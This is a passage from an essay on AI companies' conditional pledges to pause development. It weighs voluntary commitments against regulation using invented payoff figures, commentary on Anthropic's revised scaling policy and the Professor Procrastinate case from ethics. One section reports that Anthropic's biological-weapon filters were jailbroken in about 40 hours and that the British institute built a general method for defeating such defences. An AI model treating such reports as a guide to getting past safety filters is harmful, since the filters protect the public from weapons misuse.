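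Suppose a law would be worth 12 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 5, so that campaigning leaves the public with 7. If companies voluntarily do something worth 8, the law would add only 4, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 8, which is better than 7. Now suppose the companies only promise to do it later, and the public thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they will. The promise seems to be worth 7.2 and the law seems to add 4.8, so there is still no campaign. But if the true chance is 20 per cent, the promise is worth only 1.6, and the public has lost the 7 it would have gained by campaigning.

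Self-regulation that heads off a law can therefore be good for the public if the restraint is real. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence that firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as the measure of that threat. People can measure a fall in a factory's emissions when it happens, but a pledge to pause gives no comparable evidence of restraint until its trigger occurs.

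*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that might demand environmental rules: voters, activists (studied with the help of the conservation group Audubon) and government officials. In each group, relatively modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced the demand for much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If the same holds for AI, a joint announcement like the one 16 companies made in Seoul would be the most reassuring kind, even though each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach.

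Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that firms try to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so burdensome rules are unnecessary. One of his examples is stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall and may head off a tax. A circuit breaker is a conditional pause, but it works automatically, and traders have seen it halt trading.

These experiments concerned pollution, which people largely understand, and measured opinions rather than legislative votes. They are still good evidence that a modest voluntary step can satisfy people who would otherwise want more, including officials and committed activists. It is harder to establish whether AI companies' pledges have had this effect. Soon after the first scaling policies appeared, Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, complained that the policies were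 making their work harder. People had repeatedly told them that they were a minority even among those worried about AI, and that there was an acceptable way to continue development. They said that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme form of an extreme position.

Leahy and Gabe went further and accused people who privately wanted a stop, but publicly endorsed scaling policies, of lying. One reader objected that it isn't dishonest to want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 because it might pass. Another wondered whether most of the accused wanted a stop at all. Both objections are fair, but neither addresses the complaint about the effect of those endorsements. A politician who hears experts praise a plan to continue with safeguards may conclude that the experts think continuing is safe, whatever they privately believe.

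Karnofsky points out that the policies arrived in 2023, when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, and those hopes then faded. A critic may suspect that the pledges weakened the demand for law, while Karnofsky blames the political environment, and the timing doesn't settle which explanation is correct. Karnofsky is probably at least partly right, since people who think AI is harmless have little reason to want a law, whatever companies promise.

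Voluntary pledges are more likely to delay regulation than to prevent it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time, and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reviews the argument that voluntary measures may usefully replace law because they are cheaper, and notes that the benefit depends on firms making a genuine effort and not just "greenwashing". Most industries can tolerate a two-year delay in a new rule. But if AI models cross the next danger thresholds within two years, as Anthropic's leaders thought they might, a similar delay could leave no time to make a law first.

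Companies may also be most willing to make the pledges they least expect to have to keep. A promise to stop later requires no change today, and a company confident that it will find an argument for continuing gives up little by signing. The number of companies with a plan to stop is therefore poor evidence of how many would stop.

### The pressure not to sound the alarm

A pledge to pause gives a company a reason to avoid concluding that the pause has been triggered. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to halt or slow down if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could greatly damage the company with little public benefit. He felt this pressure on the company's risk assessments, and also felt pressure to say that the planned protections were on track, though he does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Williams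 and Freund report the company's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that it had reached a threshold, which could leave outsiders with a misleading picture of the risk. They see a similar defect in a broad escape clause, because a company that wants to use it has to argue that its model adds little danger.

q depends on whether someone declares that the trigger has occurred and whether the company then pauses, and the pledge affects both. Suppose that without a pledge, staff would declare a real danger 90 per cent of the time and the company would pause after 20 per cent of those declarations, so q is 0.18. With a pledge, the company would pause after 90 per cent of declarations, but because the consequence is so severe, staff would declare the danger only 30 per cent of the time, and q is 0.27. The pledge has made a pause more likely, but outsiders' chance of hearing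 about the danger has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent.

A warning has some value even if the company doesn't pause, because governments, customers and rivals can act on it. Suppose a warning without a pause is worth 35 and an undeclared danger is worth 20, as before. If alignment proves hard, the average result is 36.7 with the pledge and 41.6 without it. The pledge is better only if a warning without a pause is worth less than about 28. These figures are invented, but they fit Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic will find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so no longer obliges it to stop.

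Critics draw the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's account. One replied that if the prospect of a costly pause was distorting Anthropic's judgment, the company's ability to govern itself was in doubt, and that it had simply removed the consequence. The critic added that the tension between commercial success and safety would only grow, and that Anthropic would now be free to deploy really unsafe models. Karnofsky answered that he was describing psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes even where governance has not failed.

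The critic is right that the underlying conflict remains. Even without a pause pledge, a public finding that a model is dangerous could alarm customers, regulators and shareholders. But Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate its Level 3 protections gives Karnofsky's side some support. The protections were expensive but bearable, and a company is more likely to judge honestly whether a trigger has been met when it can bear the consequence.

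Rivals can provide some of the missing scrutiny. According to a commenter under Karnofsky's post, Noam Brown of OpenAI publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research. A competitor has the expertise to spot a weak test and a motive to point it out, though it sees only what the company publishes.

### What a loose pledge can still do

Pledges have also produced real protection. Karnofsky's clearest example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic's scaling policy made its models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritised the company's main defence, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

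Inventing the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide whom to exempt, and work with partners that offer Claude on other platforms so that they ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments, and many had other priorities. Because the goal was public and the leadership supported it, anyone whose decision endangered it met resistance. The Responsible Scaling Officer met with the departments regularly to coordinate the work.

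None of this required anyone to believe that Anthropic would really halt. Karnofsky says the old policy never made people sacrifice every other aim, and that it worked mostly because staff knew what the company had publicly said it would do. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews still give staff a strong incentive, even without the threat of a pause.

How much protection the filters give remains in dispute. A critic commenting on the same post estimated that any model could be jailbroken in about ten hours, but relied on an example involving a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's claim did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example said they had later beaten the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and had reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute also developed a general method for defeating such defences,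 but it took many months. An attacker who has to send many suspicious requests while searching for a weakness is also easier to catch. The filters seem to be a meaningful obstacle but far from a complete one, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether they were worth all the effort that went into them.

Putting its reasoning in writing also affected how Anthropic made decisions. When the company activated the Level 3 protections, it published a report on why it thought it had met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that it helped the company see where it was weakest. Afterwards, when people proposed changes to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. The company could still make the changes, but it had to think about them first.

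Another benefit of pledges is that they can shape laws. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say that these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Both this effect and the seemingly contrary one that Malhotra and colleagues found for pollution may be real, because a voluntary programme can reduce the demand for strict rules while providing the text for mild ones.

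Karnofsky says that no law has come close to requiring a pause under particular circumstances. A commenter replied that the European code of practice already directs developers to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. That amounts to a conditional pause, but the developer makes the determination using the methods in its own framework, so a company that wants to continue largely decides whether it may. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. Such laws make it harder for a company to ignore its policy, but do less to stop it from adopting a weaker one.

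The policies may also have improved shared understanding of the risks. Karnofsky thinks they encouraged companies to connect test results to particular dangers and to strengthen their safeguards as models became more capable. thezvi is less impressed, and notes that the policies did not produce agreement about how dangerous any given model is, especially in biology. But people are still better off disagreeing about the same published evidence than having none.

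As Karnofsky argues, a promise need not be binding to bring these benefits. But it probably does not bring them if nobody believes it, because a company is embarrassed to miss a goal only if somebody expected it to succeed. In the worked example, observers do best to put q well above zero but below 56 per cent, so that they hold the company to its word and keep pressing for other protection.

### How far companies have kept earlier promises

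How well companies have kept simpler promises gives a rough idea of how far to trust the harder ones. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025. In March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with a framework, including Anthropic. There were 16 original signatories, so even if all 12 were among them, a quarter of the signatories had published nothing comparable.

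In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight earlier commitments, dating from 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights without disclosing it could still score badly, so these figures measure how much outsiders could confirm and may understate what companies did.

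None of this is an estimate of q, because publishing a framework takes little sacrifice and a company can do it at any time, whereas a pause takes a large sacrifice at the worst moment. The closest thing to a direct test is Anthropic's conduct under its policy. It put the Level 3 protections in place when its rules called for them, but rewrote the rules before the next level could require a halt. This is only one company, though it had emphasized its promises the most.

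thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there is more hope in a company taking a stand today than in its promising to take one later, and gives Anthropic credit for standing up to the American Department of War. The pauses of 2026 fit this view. Almost all of them were decisions that the companies made at the time, and hardly any carried out an earlier pledge. Someone who dismissed every pledge in the spring might therefore have underestimated how willing the companies would be to pause in the autumn.

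### Closing the gap between belief and truth

The simplest remedy is for a company to say under what conditions it would really stop. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, and so does thezvi, who thinks that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. This frankness helps most when people have some other protection to turn to. In the worked example, if admitting the truth lowers q from 0.2 back to 0.1 but makes observers press for safety work again, the outcome improves from 79.6 to 81.9. If the observers would have waited regardless, it falls to 77.8.

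Williams and Freund fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change to Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return. Some people now discount Anthropic's promises. Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged how policy and coordination would develop and is trying to work out which firm commitments do the most good. Habryka replied that a company can't learn this by making firm commitments and then dropping them, because commitments it is trying out are not firm.

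A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post pointed out that Anthropic had not signed any public statement that it would pause if everyone else did. Such a statement would have little downside for Anthropic, and outsiders would know exactly which part of the promise the company still held to. Karnofsky also has a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and Habryka asked him to publish it. The document would not bind anyone, but observers could compare it with later events.

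A developer could go further and publish an estimate of q. A useful estimate would give separate figures for pauses of two weeks, six months and two years, because evidence about short pauses is only weakly relevant to long ones. The company could also collect anonymous estimates from its staff and publish them beside those of its executives. The figures would not have to be precise, because observers in the example need to know only whether q is above or below 56 per cent.

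Good estimates would also correct excessive distrust. Suppose that a short pause would be enough and the company has an 80 per cent chance of making one. An observer who believes the company will never pause presses for safety work and gets 88.2 points, when waiting would have given 90.4. The loss of 2.2 points is almost as large as the loss from false reassurance in the first example.

A company is a biased judge of itself, and triggers occur too rarely for anyone to check the accuracy of its published estimate. Outsiders can run their own forecasts, as Habryka did with his market, but the wording of the question matters. A forecaster could have been right that the scaling policy would not force a pause and still not have foreseen Anthropic's pauses in August and November, which happened for other reasons. As another check, thezvi has personally promised to say so publicly if Anthropic ever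 makes an extended and costly pause.

Outside audit deals best with distorted assessment, because an auditor who sees the test results does not lose money by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund complain that under the new policy Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its published reports. Independent review is compulsory only if the model is very capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund suggest that the company promise to work with suitable reviewers as they appear, which would encourage people to set up review organisations.

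Karnofsky explains the caution in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and speak about it with great credibility, and Anthropic could hardly respond in public without revealing secrets. Truly independent reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees share social circles with people at safety non-profits and could become major donors to those non-profits, and government agencies are unlikely to want to judge one company in public. When he wrote in February, Anthropic had tried outside review on only one of its four main categories of risk. METR's access since October goes much further.

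An audit can also create false reassurance. One commenter could not imagine METR, the British institute or any other evaluator telling Anthropic not to deploy a model and Anthropic obeying. In that case the evaluator's presence would make the company look careful without restraining it. Another commenter, who appears to work at Anthropic, thought at least a dozen people would resign and speak out if the company hid serious evidence of danger. Both could be right, since staff who would expose a hidden danger might still accept an open decision to continue. An auditor can guard against misplaced trust by stating in each report what it did not examine, including whether the company would stop if a test went badly.

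## Whether planning for no pause makes a pause less likely

The calculations so far have mostly treated q as something planners estimate but don't affect, like a farmer estimating the chance of rain. But a company that prepares for a future without a pause may make a pause less likely. It may let its plans for a halt lapse, and its rivals, regulators and staff may notice and expect less of the company.

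In the worked example, if q is 0.5, shifting effort into safety work is worth 85.5 and waiting is worth 85, so a sophisticated planner shifts. Suppose the planner's estimate of 0.5 was correct, but everyone who sees the shift concludes that the company has given up on pausing, and q falls to 0.2 as a result. Shifting is then worth only 82.8, less than the 85 the planner would have got by waiting.

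The mistake was to use one q for both options. A careful sophisticated planner estimates what q will be after each action, then uses those two values to compare 76 + 18q for waiting with 81 + 9q for shifting. How much this matters depends on the starting value of q.

| q if the company waits | Worth of waiting | Worth of shifting if q does not change | Fall in q that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
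| 10% | 77.8 | 81.9 | None |
| 30% | 81.4 | 83.7 | More than 26 points |
| 40% | 83.2 | 84.6 | More than 16 points |
| 50% | 85.0 | 85.5 | More than 6 points |

If q, the chance of a pause, starts below about 28 per cent, shifting beats waiting even if it reduces q to zero, because shifting is then still worth 81 points and waiting is worth less. A funder who accepts the estimate of 10 per cent for a long unilateral halt can therefore support safety work without much worry about making a pause less likely. At worst, the support removes that 10 per cent chance, which lowers the expected value by 0.9 points. Shifting can also make a pause more likely. If q is 60 per cent, waiting is slightly better when shifting leaves q unchanged, but shifting is better if it raises q by more than about 4 percentage points.

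The objection is more troubling when many planners share the same low estimate. Suppose that several companies and governments could raise q from 0.1 to 0.6 if all of them prepared for a pause, each giving up 4 points to do so, but that one preparing alone would not raise q. The result is worth 82.8 if all of them prepare, and 81.9 if all of them expect no pause and shift effort instead. Either expectation proves correct if everyone holds it. But a planner who prepares alone ends up with 73.8, so preparing makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that the others will too. An agreement that takes effect only when everyone has signed, like the researchers' pledge described earlier, would remove the risk of preparing alone.

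### How an expectation could spread

A developer that would stop if its rivals did has to estimate how likely they are to stop, and its estimate will fall if the company with the best-known promise to pause withdraws it. Karnofsky considered this worry in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had not announced it would proceed whatever the danger, and that he would not want it to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like an alternative. This leaves room for a joint pause, but if a rival had the same policy, both companies would be waiting for a pause to look possible.

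Politicians may take companies at their word. Karnofsky described two ways regulators might react to Anthropic's change. They might dismiss the companies' safety standards as insincere, since the companies don't plan to meet them, and decide they aren't worth turning into law. Or they might conclude that Anthropic can't keep the risks low without regulation and that governments can't leave the matter to companies. The first reaction would lower q and the second would raise it. He thought both conclusions were mostly true and the overall effect unclear.

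Advocates who expect to lose may stop trying or fail to raise money. One campaigner in the same discussion said that his group had worked for a conditional treaty and would happily support an unconditional pause, but that there was no appetite for either. He wanted the money that had gone into testing models to go into lobbying and raising public awareness, and asked why awareness projects still had no significant funding. Funders who hold back because a pause looks unlikely may make it even less likely.

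Pessimism can also raise q, because people who don't trust a company to stop have more reason to demand a law or an outside inspector. Even a company that doesn't expect to pause alone can keep a proposal for such a law ready. Karnofsky wanted Anthropic's revised policy to include industry-wide recommendations that the company could endorse as law if political will suddenly grew. He had in mind a system like American drug regulation, in which developers would have to make the case that their risks were low.

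He also suggested that staying in the race might make a joint pause more likely. Other developers may be more willing to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't think they are winning, and the leading developer is "the most credible party to offer or advocate a draw". If that is right, a company that stops alone becomes less able to persuade everyone else to stop.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for the United States. Lifland wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

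Karnofsky expects at least some rivals to see restraint as an opening, while Lifland hopes that China's government would see it as sincere. If a leader offers a draw without stopping first, the others may suspect it of trying to preserve its lead. China's state press reacted this way to Amodei's September proposal. Lifland's plan might overcome this suspicion because the United States would give something up first, but if China did not respond, the United States would have lost part of its lead for nothing.

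### What followed when leaders spoke

Nobody has tested any of this experimentally, and one year of events is weak evidence, though the events do show which statements other people acted on.

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed the letter because they thought it neglected present misuse in favour of hypothetical threats. The pause did not happen. In September 2026 Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay, and Altman agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work.

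The comparison suggests that company leaders influence each other more than outsiders do. But the summer's break-ins had happened in the meantime, and the two reasons Amodei gave for changing his mind were the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Alberto thinks Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, also contributed to the change. If so, a departing employee did some of what critics ask chief executives to do.

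Governments responded less. The White House accord, signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, included outside evaluators, which delay companies only a little, but not the slowdown. This suggests a company can influence policy more by doing something first than by describing it.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists considered the dangers of new DNA techniques, with doing much to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. It adds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI developers look more like commercial rivals, though many of their researchers came from universities.

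Lifland's model of AI progress estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Such a short postponement gives safety researchers almost no extra time, so the value of the training delay depends mostly on whether it makes later and longer delays more likely. By the earlier arithmetic, a delay that loses 1 point has to raise q by between 6 and 11 percentage points to be worthwhile. In early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would follow Anthropic's example.

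### Whether leaders create political will or face a lack of it

Critics of Anthropic think its leaders helped create the political conditions they complain about. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that political will is "not a totally exogenous oh-well thing" and that frontier developers have a responsibility to build it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. The commenter accused Amodei of opening many of his essays by disparaging the idea of a pause. Another critic called Anthropic's reasoning fatalism, saying that the company, a leading participant in the race, treated the race as inevitable and did not mention its own part in shaping the political landscape.

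A defender of Anthropic replied that the company had supported regulation, funded political groups that did the same, tried out third-party audits and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. One reader approved of some of these actions but found nothing that would ever force Anthropic to make a significant sacrifice. He thought the political spending would hardly help to stop a race, since it was meant to secure "flexible" rules and keep America ahead. Another reader found the company's public statements cagey and suggested, charitably, that Amodei may fear heavy government intervention more than he fears leaving decisions to companies for as long as possible.

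Karnofsky answered that he does not believe a race is inevitable. He wrote that Anthropic may be able to make one less likely, but that its options depend heavily on circumstances, and that measures that slow nobody down may reduce the risk more. On the signal to regulators, he said that companies were not planning to meet the old standards on their own whether or not Anthropic changed its policy, and he saw little value in keeping regulators from learning this.

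If a prediction that there will be no pause is true, that is a good defence against the charge of misleading people, but a weaker one against the charge of helping to prevent a pause. When the people who will decide whether to pause predict that they won't, they are partly announcing a decision, and their prediction may be true because they have made it. Karnofsky can reply that the decision came long before the announcement, since nobody inside Anthropic would have carried out a pause that might last years. In that case the announcement mainly changed what others believed, though it could still have lowered q a little by making a later refusal to pause less embarrassing.

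His argument about timing addresses the effect on others more directly. He thought that if Anthropic had waited until the last possible moment to drop its promise, which might have come fairly soon, the signal for a race to the bottom would have been much worse. He had similar doubts about keeping the promise and invoking an escape clause when the time came. Many people imagined that this would cause productive public alarm, but he expected that nobody would be concerned and that other developers would learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Rivals could also draw that lesson from a promise dropped early, though, and there is no evidence on which case would make them more likely to draw it.

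Amodei's calls for regulation and pacing support parts of both positions. In June, four months after Anthropic dropped its promise, he asked for mandatory testing that would cover loss of control and automated AI research, and said that more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he asked every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Dropping the promise did not stop the company from asking for stronger rules, as some critics had feared it would. But the quick response from rivals suggests that critics were right that a leader's words can change what the industry considers possible. Amodei's calls also make it harder to defend the years in which he used his influence differently, although he maintains that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little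 sense.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it depends on how China would respond to an offer, a response American leaders can influence. Earlier in the essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's actions can change the risk. Their actions can also change the chance of a pause, at least to some extent, but he doesn't apply the argument to a pause.

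A call for pacing could make a pause less likely. Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who doubt that anyone can reliably assess future models, warn of "safety-washing", in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will act on the essay and predicts that it will keep opposing strong safety laws in practice, though he says he would love to be wrong. As a test, he proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Its answer would reveal more about the company's effect on political will than another essay would.

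### Professor Procrastinate

This dispute raises the question of how far people may treat their own future failures as facts. Philosophers discuss it through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could write it but, having agreed, would freely choose not to.

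Actualists hold that what people ought to do now depends partly on what they would do afterwards. They compare what would happen under each choice and conclude that the professor should decline. Possibilists hold that what people ought to do depends on what they could do afterwards. The best series of acts open to the professor includes agreeing, so they conclude that the professor ought to agree and to write the review.

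For a developer, agreeing to write the review corresponds to scaling up with a promise to pause, and writing it corresponds to pausing. An actualist gives the same advice as a sophisticated planner. A possibilist recommends the same first step as a naive planner but need not be naive, because a possibilist can know that the review won't get written and still think the duty remains. Resolute planning differs from both because it is a way of making sure the review gets written.

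People object to actualism because it seems to let wrongdoers excuse themselves. The professor escapes an obligation merely by being someone who wouldn't meet it. Similarly, a company could cite its own weakness under commercial pressure as a reason not to promise anything. Possibilism, by contrast, can hurt someone else. If the professor follows only the first half of its advice, the student ends up without a job through no fault of their own.

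Jackson and Pargetter thought that actualists could answer the charge. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply, in which the professor ought to decline and also ought to agree and then write the review. The professor can't do both, but ought to decline only because the review would not follow. If the professor did agree and write it, the reason for declining would no longer hold, so the professor can still do everything the professor ought to do. In the same way, a company that predicts it won't pause ought not to rely on pausing, but it still ought to scale and then actually pause, which it could do despite its prediction.

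The philosophers Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a middle position called hybridism. It separates moral obligation from a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. Sometimes a person ought, in the practical sense, to do a wrong thing now to avoid doing something worse later, but the act remains wrong. On this view, a company may be well advised to drop a promise it will break and still be at fault for being a company that would break it.

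These answers assume that there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that a free choice is open until someone makes it. This solution suits pause planning, where q is a probability. If a first-rate offer is worth 100, a second-rate one 60 and none 0, a professor who maximised expected value would agree only if the chance of writing the review was above 60 per cent. The professor could also raise that chance, for instance by clearing a week in the diary before answering. Someone who cites a low q as a reason to decline should first check whether they could raise it.

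The job candidate in the story benefits from a refusal because somebody else then reviews the paper. For a developer, the equivalent of refusing would be to stop now or to give the decision to someone more likely to pause, not to drop its promise and go on scaling. At a q of 0.1, both stopping and shifting effort beat waiting by about 4 points, so a company that admits it probably won't pause has more to do today than one that expects to keep its word. Actualism doesn't support using that admission as a reason to do less.

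### Whose conduct a planner may take as given

An outsider can usually treat a company's behaviour as a fact, just as a friend may advise the student to ask someone other than the professor. The friend isn't excusing anybody, because the friend can't write the professor's review. A small funder who believes a developer won't pause for long does nothing wrong by funding safety work on that assumption. But if a large funder, a prominent evaluator or a senator says a pause is impossible, others may give up on one. Outsiders with that much influence should estimate how much such a statement would change q before making it.

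A company has much less right to treat its own conduct as outside its control. Zimmerman (2010), in *Actualism and possibilism*, describes a reviewer named Rick who would miss his deadline although he could meet it, perhaps because he is lazy or has taken on too many other tasks. Similarly, a developer that says it can't stop usually means that it would lose too much by stopping, and the training halts of 2026 show that developers can stop for weeks at least. Its leaders may fairly treat competitors' behaviour as largely outside their control, but a leading company should be careful about claiming even that. As thezvi argues, Anthropic's race to build advanced AI induces others to race too.

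A company's employees fall between outsiders and its chief executive. A safety researcher with no say over training runs may plan around the chief executive's likely choices, as an outsider would, but can still change those choices a little by asking awkward questions or, like Coxon, by leaving publicly. The chief executive can't plan around their own choices in the same way, because a chief executive who says the company won't pause is also announcing that intention to the staff.

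A government is better placed to treat its successor's choices as given, because somebody else will make them. But it can pass laws and build agencies that are hard to undo, so it also affects q. Its predictions about foreign governments are the most likely to be self-fulfilling. According to Homeland Security News Wire, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. The American and Chinese governments each assume the other is determined to race, and each gives the other reason to think so.
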